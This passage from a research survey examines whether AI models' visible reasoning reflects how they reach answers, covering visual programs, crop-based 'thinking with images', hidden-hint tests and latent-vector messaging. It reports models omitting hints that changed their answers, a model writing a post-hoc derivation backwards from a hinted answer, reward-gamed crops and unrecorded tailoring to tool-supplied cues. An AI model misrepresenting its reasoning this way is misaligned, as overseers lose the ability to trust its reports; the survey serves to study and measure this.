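4. Five candidate programs run on all five images. A program scores 1 for each right answer, 0 for each wrong one and −0.1 for each crash, and the one with the highest average answers the original question.

One question was whether a picture contained any plastic tables. A candidate program returned "yes" if it found anything plastic or any table. It would be right for every picture with a plastic table, but it answered "yes" for all five test images, and only three of them were supposed to show one. Another candidate looked for tables, checked whether each was plastic, and got all five right.

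Among programs that answered correctly, choosing by test score raised the share rated fully correct from 77% to 86% and lowered the share rated incorrect from 14% to 5%. The paper's claim of 40% fewer programs that are right for the wrong reasons seems to be based on the first change, since the share not rated fully correct fell from 23% to 14%. Annotators found that only 75% of the images generated for the tests matched their expected answers. The most common cause of a mismatch was a missing object.

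The effect on accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers score programs that crash. The main results count a crash as a wrong answer, but the supplement also gives results for a common alternative, in which a vision model answers the question directly when the program fails. These are averages over three benchmarks, in percent:

| Model that writes the programs | If the program crashes | One program | Most common answer of five | Best of five by tests |
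|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Counts as wrong | 35.1 | 43.3 | 48.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | A vision model answers | 48.3 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B | Counts as wrong | 41.3 | 45.5 | 50.6 |
| CodeGemma-7B | A vision model answers | 47.4 | 48.3 | 50.6 |

The average gain over a single program is 11.4 points if crashes count as wrong and about 1.8 points otherwise, so most of the improvement came from avoiding programs that crash. The evidence that the programs are sounder comes from the human grades, not from accuracy.

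Panagopoulou and colleagues also tried giving a question to the vision model whenever the program's test score fell below 0.7. Accuracy on GQA was 44.9% when the vision model took over only after crashes, and rose to more than 54% for both program writers with the score threshold. The vision model's direct answers were evidently better than those of the low-scoring programs, but they included no steps for a reviewer to inspect.

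Test scores can also serve as rewards for training the model that writes the programs. Rewarding only correct answers would also reward faulty programs that reach them by luck. Rewards based on the tests gave accuracy 1.3 points higher on average than rewards based on correct answers, without using the correct answers to the training questions.

### Models that write out the sub-tasks themselves

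Running several models in sequence is slow, and vision-language models have overtaken most visual programs in accuracy. Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2025), in *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, therefore train a single model, VISTAR, to write something that resembles the record of a program. For the question of who is on the animal in the water, an example from the training data goes roughly like this:

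- Select the water, followed by the coordinates of a box.
- Find the animal in the water, which gives an elephant and its box.
- Find the person on the elephant, which gives a man and his box.
- Name the result, "man".

VISTAR writes the operations, the boxes and the answer as one text, without running a locator or cropping tool. It scored 65.1% on GQA, compared with 64.0% for the model it was trained from and 48.1% for ViperGPT, which was not trained on the benchmark.

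Reviewers checked about 300 of its outputs. In 85.2% of the cases where the final answer was right, the whole sequence of sub-tasks and intermediate results was also right. Right answers with wrong steps were therefore less common than in the ViUniT study, if the two figures are comparable at all. The mistakes were often small, such as calling a table a nightstand or locating one bus when there were two, but some were more serious, such as reversing who was wearing what.

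The 85.2% measures whether the steps are correct, not whether the model used them. In VisProg, moving the box around the laptop changes the crop, and every later line works on the changed crop. In VISTAR, the model might still answer "yes" if someone altered the laptop's coordinates, because it still has the whole photograph as input. Cheng and colleagues did not report this test. They reported only that VISTAR's steps agreed with its answers less often when its training examples left out the intermediate results.

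The training data also does little to make VISTAR depend on its steps. A language model wrote the 249,000 training examples, filling in the steps after being given the question, the correct answer, a description of the objects in the image and a list of operations. The researchers discarded examples that ended in a different answer. VISTAR could therefore learn to write steps that suit an answer it has already reached. One example that Cheng and colleagues print finds a curtain in its second step and then names a couch that no earlier step has located. They may have left out a line, but a model writing free text can continue past a missing object, where an interpreter would have stopped.

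In *Enhancing Visual Question Answering with Multimodal LLMs via Chain-of-Question Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead have the model break a question into an ordered series of sub-questions and answer each one. Their system is for questions that need outside knowledge, such as when the building in a photograph opened. It uses these question-answer pairs to search for relevant text, and attaches the best-matching explanation to each pair. The final prompt contains a caption, selected patches of the image, the original question, and all the sub-questions with their answers and explanations.

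The sub-questions affect what the search finds, so they probably influence the answer somewhat. But the last call doesn't have to use them, as in the text-only decomposition of Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also train the model to prefer sub-questions in a logical order, as judged by a smaller language model. This should make the chain easier to follow, but doesn't make the final answer depend on it.

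### What running the program settles

An executed program removes this particular doubt. If the table for the mug question shows "red" in the fifth row and "yes" in the sixth, the answer is "yes" because the colour module returned "red", and anyone can check this by changing the value and running the last lines again. Somov and colleagues got the same guarantee for marking rubrics by letting a tool add up the points. GPT-3 also cannot have worked out from the photograph that the mug was red and then written a program to match, because it never received the photograph. VISTAR could do this, and so could a model that chooses its own crops while it reasons, because both receive the image before they write anything.

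The program does not show why the language model wrote it that way. In the mug question, "to the left of the laptop" could mean left in the photograph or left for someone sitting at the keyboard. `CropLeft` uses the first meaning, and a reader can see that choice and object to it. But nothing shows whether GPT-3 considered the other meaning or only copied the pattern of an example in its prompt.

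The inside of each module is also hidden. The colour module is itself a model that takes an image and a question and returns a word, so its answer raises the same doubts as any other direct answer, on a smaller scale. It might return "red" because of the mug or because of a red tablecloth at the edge of the crop. The visual rationale doesn't show which, but a researcher could recolour the mug and rerun that line to find out.

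How much a program reveals therefore depends on how finely it divides the question. A program with the single line `Vqa(image=IMAGE, question='Is the mug to the left of the laptop red?')` would run but show none of the steps behind the answer. Subramanian and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on the text questions by including a module that could extract the answer directly from the passage. This raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but the penalty on the other modules' outputs also rose, from 6.9 to 9.5.

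Some systems let a vision model answer the question when the program crashes. The program does not show this shortcut, so unless the interface marks those answers, a reader will see sensible code beside an answer that the code did not produce.

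## Vision models that crop and zoom before they answer

In a visual program, a module that names a colour receives only the crop that an earlier line produced, so its answer has to come from that crop. Newer vision-language models choose their own crops while they reason. In this method, known as thinking with images, the model writes a thought, calls a tool that enlarges part of the picture, and continues with the enlarged region in its context. In the open models that researchers have tested, replacing a crop with the wrong part of the picture hardly changed accuracy, and a model trained without ever receiving its crops did about as well as one that received them. The crops therefore may not show where the model found its answer, even though they appear to.

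### One question through the loop

V* Bench is a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. One of them asks for the colour of a pink-haired woman's handbag. A model that thinks with images would handle it roughly like this:

1. The model receives the photograph, the question and a description of the crop tool.
2. It writes that it should look at the area around the woman, then calls the tool. The call contains four numbers for the corners of a box and the number of the image to crop.
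3. A program cuts out the box, enlarges it and adds it to the context as a second image.
4. The model continues writing. It can crop again, from the photograph or from an earlier crop, or give its answer, "white".

The whole photograph stays in the context throughout, so the model can also answer from that and ignore the crop.

*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with introducing the method at industrial scale in April 2025, although some research systems had cropped images before. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, open systems of about 7 billion parameters, work the same way. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, using rewards that encouraged cropping but did not check whether the crops showed anything useful.

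### Swapping in the wrong crop

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran an intervention test on both systems, changing the picture and the text separately. They changed the picture by moving and resizing the crop box at random until it barely overlapped the original. They changed the text by having GPT-4o plant a single mistake, such as replacing "white" with another of the offered colours wherever it appeared. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. HR-Bench uses even larger images, at 4K and 8K resolution.

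| Model | Benchmark | Wrong crop | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −3.16 |

On V* Bench, DeepEyes answered a net two fewer of the 191 questions correctly with the wrong crop, and 25 fewer with the mistake in the text. All the changes in the last column are statistically significant, but none of those for wrong crops are. Replacing the crops with random noise had similarly little effect on V* Bench, changing DeepEyes's score by −0.52 points and Pixel-Reasoner's by +0.55. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual evidence in their own reasoning.

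The comparison is somewhat biased against the crops, because the planted mistake gives the model a specific wrong answer, while a misplaced crop usually just removes some evidence. A model that receives a picture of empty pavement can go back to the photograph. A crop that shows a handbag of another colour would be a closer match to the planted mistake. The test also keeps the text fixed, including anything the model had already written about the original crop. If that text says the bag is white, the information from the crop is still in the context after the crop is gone. The test is therefore good evidence that the final answer seldom needs the crop itself, but the crop may have influenced the text that came before the answer.

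### What the crops show

A crop can be useful to a reviewer even if the model ignores it, provided it shows the right thing. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score whether crops do this, on relevance and sufficiency. To score relevance, GPT-4o receives the question, the crops and the model's answer, and decides whether the crops support everything in the answer. To score sufficiency, it receives only the question and the crops with their positions, and the crops count as sufficient if it can answer the question correctly.

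On V* Bench, 50.0% of DeepEyes' answers had relevant crops and 59.4% had sufficient ones. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%, so a reviewer who saw only its crops could have confirmed the answer in about four cases in ten. The researchers labelled all the V* Bench cases by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with their labels about 90% of the time on both scores.

The averages combine types of question with very different results. DeepEyes' crops were sufficient for 85.4% of the questions about one object's attributes but only 19.4% of those about where two objects are relative to each other. Its crops covered less than 1% of the photograph on average, and a box that small rarely contains both objects. DeepEyes still answered 86.8% of the placement questions correctly, so most of those answers must have come from the whole photograph or a lucky guess rather than from the crop.

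A crop that is sufficient to answer a question may still have little influence on the model's answer. On the attribute questions, DeepEyes' crops were mostly good, yet replacing them with wrong ones lowered accuracy by only 0.87 points, or one question out of 115. The model could apparently see the object well enough without them.

### Rewarding small, sufficient crops

Liu and colleagues blame the way these models learn. If the reward for a crop doesn't depend on what it shows, a model can earn it with any crop and work out the answer some other way. They therefore trained a new model, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a reward that takes the content of the crops into account:

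reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × *s* × *m*

The first two terms reward a right answer and a correctly formatted reply. The term *s* is 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term *m* rewards small crops. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and *m* is the average amount of cropped image across those attempts divided by the amount in the attempt being scored, up to a maximum of 2.

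Suppose the eight attempts average 400 image tokens, the units in which a model receives a picture. A sufficient crop of 200 tokens has an *m* of 2 and adds 1 to the reward. A sufficient crop of 1,600 tokens adds only 0.125, and a tiny crop that misses the handbag adds nothing.

The researchers compared this reward with three alternatives, all starting from the same model. These are the results on V* Bench, where the last column gives the combined area of all the crops as a share of the photograph:

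| Reward | Relevant (%) | Sufficient (%) | Area cropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 20.0 | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| With a bonus for using crops, as in Pixel-Reasoner | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| With sufficiency but not size | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199.2 |
| With sufficiency and size | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4.3 |

The bonus for using crops produced the worst crops. Rewarding sufficiency alone led the model to select the whole photograph as its crop twice, which is why the area is close to 200%. Only the full reward produced small crops that usually contained the answer, and it brought sufficiency to 75.9%, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. The gain came mainly from questions about one object. On HR-Bench questions about several objects, the new model's crops were sufficient no more often than Pixel-Reasoner's.

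The new model's answers also depended more on its crops. A wrong crop lowered its accuracy on V* Bench by a statistically significant 3.66 points, or seven questions. On HR-Bench the average drops were 0.63 and 1.66 points, and neither was significant. The new model was also more sensitive to mistakes in the text, which lowered its V* Bench accuracy by 17.80 points. A wrong crop therefore had about a fifth of the effect of a textual mistake, the same proportion as in Pixel-Reasoner. Training may have made the model depend more on both its text and its crops without making the crops more important relative to the text.

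A model that has already found the white handbag in the photograph can earn the full reward by drawing a neat box around it, as with other rewards for convincing steps. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between their two scores and accuracy, although the new model scored 91.1% on V* Bench, against 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner and 89.0% for DeepEyes. The clearest benefit is to reviewers, who get a crop much more likely to show what the question is about.

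### Calling the tool without receiving the picture

A model that has learned to expect crops might behave oddly when they are wrong or missing. Shao and colleagues avoided this by removing the crops from training as well. In their method, TextCall, the model still writes its thought and calls the crop tool, but receives a short note that the image output was skipped. For comparison, they trained a second model with the crops left in. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned from the same 65,000 examples, collected for DeepEyes V2, a successor to DeepEyes.

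Accuracies are in percent. The last column is the average over six benchmarks, which also include MMStar (a general test) and the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench (a test of spatial understanding).

| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CV-Bench 3D | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the pictures | 78.53 | 69.25 | 64.38 | 72.17 | 69.84 |
| Trained without them (TextCall) | 78.01 | 73.12 | 67.50 | 73.67 | 71.23 |
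| Untrained, using the tool | 62.83 | 54.75 | 50.00 | 68.67 | 60.85 |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.63 | 71.25 | 68.62 | 84.83 | 73.93 |

TextCall was 1.39 points better on average, and the difference on V* Bench was a single question. TextCall was also faster, because the model had no extra pictures to process. The average time per V* Bench question fell from 4.12 to 2.91 seconds.

Shao and colleagues infer that the benefit of tool training comes from the text of the tool call, which specifies where to look and for what. But these benchmarks may simply not need the crops. The original model, answering directly with no tool and no extra training (bottom row of the table), beat the model trained with pictures on all six benchmarks and TextCall on five. Asking the untrained model to use the tool lowered its average by about 13 points, and training recovered most of that loss. Neither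 the pictures nor the text produced an overall gain over direct answering.

In the first of three further experiments, the researchers trained models on a smaller set of 9,500 examples and removed parts of the text. The average over three benchmarks was 73.13% with both the reasoning and the cropping code, 66.32% with the reasoning alone, 61.83% with the code alone, and 71.63% with neither. Accuracy on V* Bench was higher with neither than with both. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on empty steps falls back on answering directly. That is probably right, but if so, the experiment can't show that the text improves on direct answering.

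In the second test, they shuffled the coordinates in the training examples, so a crop call could point anywhere. Models trained on correct coordinates averaged 78.3%, and models trained on shuffled ones averaged 78.6%. The researchers concluded that specifying a region may matter while the coordinate values do not. However, a model trained on text with no coordinates averaged 77.9%, so even specifying a region made little difference in this test.

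The third was an audit of 1,000 training examples. Gemini 3 Flash answered 51.2% of the questions correctly from the question alone, 73.5% when also given the image, and 73.1% when given the model's first thought and cropping code instead of the image. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the text can replace the returned crop. But the audit used the original image, not the crop. The first thought also came from a model that had access to the image, so it may have described what the image showed. The researchers found that the answer rarely appeared in the code, but did not report checking whether it appeared in the thought.

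The results of further reinforcement learning also fit the simpler explanation. By step 300, the model that received pictures had stopped calling the tool and answered directly, while TextCall still used the tool on about 75% of questions at step 800. The reward included no bonus for tool use, and Shao and colleagues suggest that direct answers may have earned the first model about as much reward with less work. DeepEyes V2 had reported stable tool use with more training data, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

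Shao and colleagues limit their claims to one base model, one training set, one random seed and one set of benchmarks that mostly test perception. They recommend reporting future systems' results with the pictures removed, so that readers can tell whether the pictures matter. The untrained model's score when answering directly would be just as useful.

### Checking each description against the image

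Many vision-language models write about an image without cropping it, so readers have only the text to examine. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how often that text describes something that isn't in the image. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes its own description of the image, then splits the chain of thought into steps and labels each one as perception (such as "there is a dog on the left") or reasoning (such as "so there are three animals in total"). It checks only the perception steps against the image. Uppaal and colleagues call a step that passes "faithful", which again means only that the evidence supports it.

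For ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 8.4% of perception steps were unsupported on MMVP, 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, a benchmark designed to provoke such mistakes. Answers were sometimes right after unsupported descriptions and wrong after accurate ones. The judge's counts of unsupported steps per answer correlated fairly well with those of two human annotators (0.69, where 1 is perfect), but matching counts could still refer to different steps.

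The researchers also tried to repair the steps. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first unsupported step and has the original model rewrite it, allowing up to three attempts. The original model then continues from the corrected text. On the three benchmarks, this reduced the share of unsupported steps to 1.7%, 4.8% and 7.9%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points.

The improvement with Claude as the checker may have come from the help of a stronger model rather than from better-supported steps. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the checking on MMVP instead, unsupported steps fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. The low error rates also partly reflect agreement between two versions of Claude, because one found the errors and the other did the scoring. Of the 5,532 steps that the checker sent back, 40% still did not pass after three repair attempts.

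### Removing an object from the image

An accurate description may still leave out what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (September 2026) tests for this by changing the image instead of the steps. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers measure how far the model's answer probabilities move. If one answer falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the others gain the difference, the shift is 0.3. The researchers then check whether the model's explanations mention the object. Explanations that reflect what influenced the answer should mention objects with large effects more often than objects with small ones.

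The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object, so 0 means no relationship. The researchers tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of images from two datasets. A-OKVQA contains multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge, and in SNLI-VE the model judges whether a statement follows from an image.

| When the model writes its explanation | A-OKVQA | SNLI-VE |
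|---|---|---|
| Before the answer (chain of thought) | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| After the answer | 0.303 | 0.264 |

All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means that the size of an object's effect accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the explanation mentions it. Some explanations left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities, while others mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them.

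More surprisingly, explanations written after the answer did better than those written before it, for every model on both datasets. They can't have contributed to an answer that already existed, but they indicated somewhat better which objects had influenced it. An explanation that the answer depends on can therefore be less complete than one it doesn't depend on. A developer who wants the text to shape the answer would ask for it first, while one who only wants to know what mattered in the image might do better to ask afterwards.

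Part of the difference may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce 500 SNLI-VE images without removing anything, and tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the results. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first. When the editor removed an object, the shifts were 0.096 and 0.138. Removal added about 0.06 in both cases, but more than half of the shift in the reasoning-first condition appeared even when nothing was missing. A trivial change in the image can alter a chain of thought, and such random variation would weaken the correlation even if the text mentioned the right objects.

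The pipeline also produced a faulty edit or description in about 12% of 141 manually checked examples. None of the models could crop the image, and the researchers switched off any built-in reasoning modes. The scores therefore apply to explanations that models write on request, and training models to reason for longer could raise or lower those scores.

### Questions that need the crop, and stronger models

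If a model can read the handbag's colour from the full photograph, it doesn't need the crop, and an intervention test will correctly show that the model didn't use it. V* Bench is a poor test of whether models use their crops when they need them.

Some evidence suggests that crops can carry information. Liu and colleagues' sufficiency scores allow an unplanned comparison, because the model rewarded for sufficiency alone sent GPT-4o the whole photograph. GPT-4o answered 59.1% of the V* Bench attribute questions correctly with the whole photograph, and 89.6% with the small crops from the model trained on the full reward. GPT-4o, now an old model, evidently missed details in the full photograph that it could see in a crop. Crops did not help it with placement questions, and on HR-Bench 8K its accuracy on questions about several objects was far lower with the small crops (24.2%) than with the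 full image (58.0%).

Shao and colleagues list mixed earlier results on how much the crops help. DeepEyes reported that reasoning with crops beat reasoning in text alone by 11.8 points on HR-Bench 8K. Another study attributed over 70% of the gains from this kind of training to the model's own improved ability, leaving less than 30% for the tool. Shao and colleagues also suggest that a returned picture might be indispensable for tasks where words may be too coarse to capture the differences that matter, such as imagining how a folded object would look or comparing slightly different curves in two architectural drawings. Their only test of these ideas was a 50-question jigsaw experiment, in which models trained with and without returned pictures had almost the same average accuracy.

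A more direct test would make the crop necessary. Researchers could shrink the photograph until the handbag is too small to make out and let the tool crop from the full-size original. If the model answered correctly with the right crop, failed with a wrong one, and said "black" when the crop showed a black bag, it would be using the crop. If its accuracy stayed high with the wrong crops, the questions would be too easy to guess.

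Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues ran their crop experiments on a frontier model, and their results are hard to extrapolate. A stronger model may extract more detail from the original photograph and need its crops even less. Or it may rely on them more, having been trained on harder tasks where ignoring the crop leads to wrong answers. The method also works on closed models, since a researcher who supplies the crop tool through a developer's interface can return any picture they like.

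A developer who needs the crop to determine the answer could enforce this now by sending only the question and the crops to a final model call, as visual programs do. GPT-4o's sufficiency scores give a rough idea of how much accuracy this would lose. With only the crops from Liu and colleagues' best model, GPT-4o correctly answered 75.9% of the V* Bench questions and 44.7% of those from HR-Bench 8K. The model that made the crops still had the whole photograph in its context and scored 91.1% and 72.2%.

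## Written reasoning tested with hidden cues and internal measurements

Guided pipelines are built from single model calls, which might crop an image, check a solution or draft a medical note. If the text from one call misrepresents how the model reached its answer, any pipeline that uses such calls has the same problem. Reasoning models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer, although the rate depends heavily on the hint, the model and the judge. Researchers measuring internal activity have also found a model describing a method it did not use. Researchers disagree about how much these findings reduce the value of written reasoning.

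### Hints that changed the answer

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to the summary in *Lie to Me*, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not obviously explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

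*Lie to Me* repeats the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong choice. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer the hint pointed to. The five text hints were influential in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought treated the answer as depending on the hint. By this standard, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

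A second method searched each chain for phrases such as "professor said" and accepted any match. Three other models voted on the chains without a match. The two methods gave quite different results:

| Hint | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Accepted by phrase search and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
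| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion is second from the bottom in one column and at the top in the other. A model might write that the professor favours (B), say it will solve the problem itself, and then argue for (B). The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for dependence might not. A single "faithfulness rate" can therefore leave it unclear whether the researchers measured how often models mention a hint or how often they disclose its influence.

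The same uncertainty affects comparisons between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me* and 39% in Anthropic's test. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to its more explicit hints, its broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model, so the higher figure does not establish progress.

Some apparent omissions may also be coincidences. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers, or about 11%. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's reasoning, so some of those answers may have switched to the hinted choice by chance, in which case the model would have had nothing to disclose. This could lower the score for weak hints in particular.

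A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Lie to Me* suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though short answers would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a pipeline that passes only the answer to the next stage usually drops the evidence that a hint was involved.

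### Preferences that arrive through a tool

In an agent or a pipeline, a misleading influence often comes from a retrieved document or a tool's output rather than the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters in 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

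The cues reveal a preference, such as whether the user is liberal or conservative. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model might receive a plain summary of the user's politics, or raw emails or browsing history from which it has to infer them. Either can appear, with the same wording, in the user's message or in a tool's output.

Gema and colleagues ask for more than a mention of the preference. The chain of thought has to state the decision to tailor the answer to it. They combine two rates into a third:

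unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the written reasoning records that decision in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no record of that decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. The gap between inferred and stated preferences remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw texts that the models had rated about equally clear, so difficulty in reading the raw texts does not fully explain it.

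The cues may not have caused all the answers that matched them. Each scenario comes with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it about half the time, and the observed rates were between 43% and 58%. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not committed to a side when given no cue, but some matches could still be coincidences. If cues from tools have less influence, more of the matches with them will be coincidences, and the chain of thought can't record a decision to follow the cue if the model never made one. That could account for part of the gap.

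Changing the instructions did not reliably help. The researchers told the models to name the source of relevant information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues on seven models, but on four of those seven, mainly because the models became worse at recording the influence of the user's message. The gap widened on four others. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

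### Two accounts of the same sum

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it computed its answer. An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to one another and to the output. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognizable.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model computed the sum along parallel paths. Some features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others did more exact parts of the addition. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

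The description is correct arithmetic and would convince almost anyone, but it leaves out the lookup features. The model also wrote it afterwards, rather than as a chain of thought before the answer. The example shows that a model can describe its own computation poorly, but not that a model would ignore the carrying steps if it wrote them out before reaching 95.

In a second example from the same work, the model did write its reasoning before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included a cosine of 0.8 and ended at 4. The internal analysis indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it led to 4, even though the written derivation makes the cosine look like a reason for the answer.

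Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by reading also applies to experts. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for visible problems, such as skipped steps or a one-sided selection of reasons, and found them in 185 (about 23%) of the 790 chains that ended in a correct answer.

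These labels are useful for finding incoherent reasoning. The experts agreed closely, although they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. But the digit-by-digit account of 36 + 59 has no visible flaw, so the experts would presumably have called it faithful. Conversely, a chain that skips a step might accurately describe a computation that skipped it too.

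### Looking in the right place and describing it wrongly

Researchers can also inspect which parts of an image a vision-language model attends to by looking at its attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input contributes when the model computes the next word. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared these weights with what models wrote about pairs of nearly identical photographs.

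The benchmark has 3,000 pairs. In each, the researchers changed the colour or position of an object or removed it, sometimes making up to five changes. Finding a difference requires the model to look at both pictures, since general knowledge about street scenes or kitchens will not reveal what changed. Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure:

- In perceptual blindness, the model gives little attention to the changed region and apparently guesses.
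- In perception-reasoning dissociation, the model attends to the right region but describes the wrong change.

The second failure is more interesting for a reader of the reasoning, because the text conflicts with evidence the model seems to have had. But attention to a region does not establish that the model recognized what was there, just as a person can look straight at a jacket and misjudge its colour. Lv and colleagues call the wrong description a rationalization that overrides what the model saw. That claim requires evidence that the correct colour was present internally and that the text then departed from it.

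They also found that attention to the image declined as the reasoning went on. In response, they increased attention to the image, weakened later processing when it seemed to override the visual information, and favoured words that depended on the relevant region. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the score for consistent answers from 38.2 to 43.8 and the score for agreement between the reasoning and the images from 29.5 to 33.7. The intervention is better evidence than the attention maps alone that the model's internal handling of the image affects the text. Because it changes three things at once, it does not show that declining attention was the main cause.

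The benchmark's numerical scores do not measure how the written reasoning relates to the model's computation. Its "reasoning faithfulness" score measures whether that reasoning matches the actual differences between the photographs, so a model that accurately reported a mistaken perception would lose points. GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5% of cases, but its reasoning scored only 58.3, which shows that detecting some difference is easier than describing it correctly.

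In another test, models answer whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. As the differences became harder to see, contradictions rose from 5.0% to 22.8% for GPT-4o and from 16.5% to 37.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Lv and colleagues interpret this as guessing under uncertainty. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. Perhaps they did not see the small differences and consistently answered that the pictures were the same.

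### Messages made of numbers

When agents exchange text, a reader can at least check it. Some systems instead pass internal vectors, lists of numbers from one model's computation, directly to another model. Developers hope this saves time and preserves information that would be lost when the sender chooses particular words.

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the receiver used the information in the vectors, because the extra input may change its behaviour in some other way. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu proposed a test for this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* They keep the receiver's question and settings fixed and change only the message. The receiver gets no message, the sender's message about the current question, or the sender's message about a different question of similar length, which has the right form but the wrong content.

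They applied the test to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in a system that passes on the sender's cache, the stored intermediate results for text the model has already processed. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Adding a message about another question | Replacing it with the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, grade-school maths | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
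| 8B, grade-school maths | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| 4B, competition maths | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| 8B, competition maths | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

In the first row, communication made almost no overall difference because receiving any message hurt the receiver, but the right content recovered most of the loss. In the last row, most of the gain came from receiving a message at all, even one about another problem. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that the 8B agents had communicated well on competition maths, although the relevant information they exchanged may have contributed very little.

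Each row covers only 40 to 100 questions, and the signs in the second row are uncertain. The contrast in the first row is firmer because the uncertainty intervals for both parts exclude zero.

Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On grade-school maths, the 4B receiver did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. The content of the message was useful on this task, but getting it from a second agent may not have helped.

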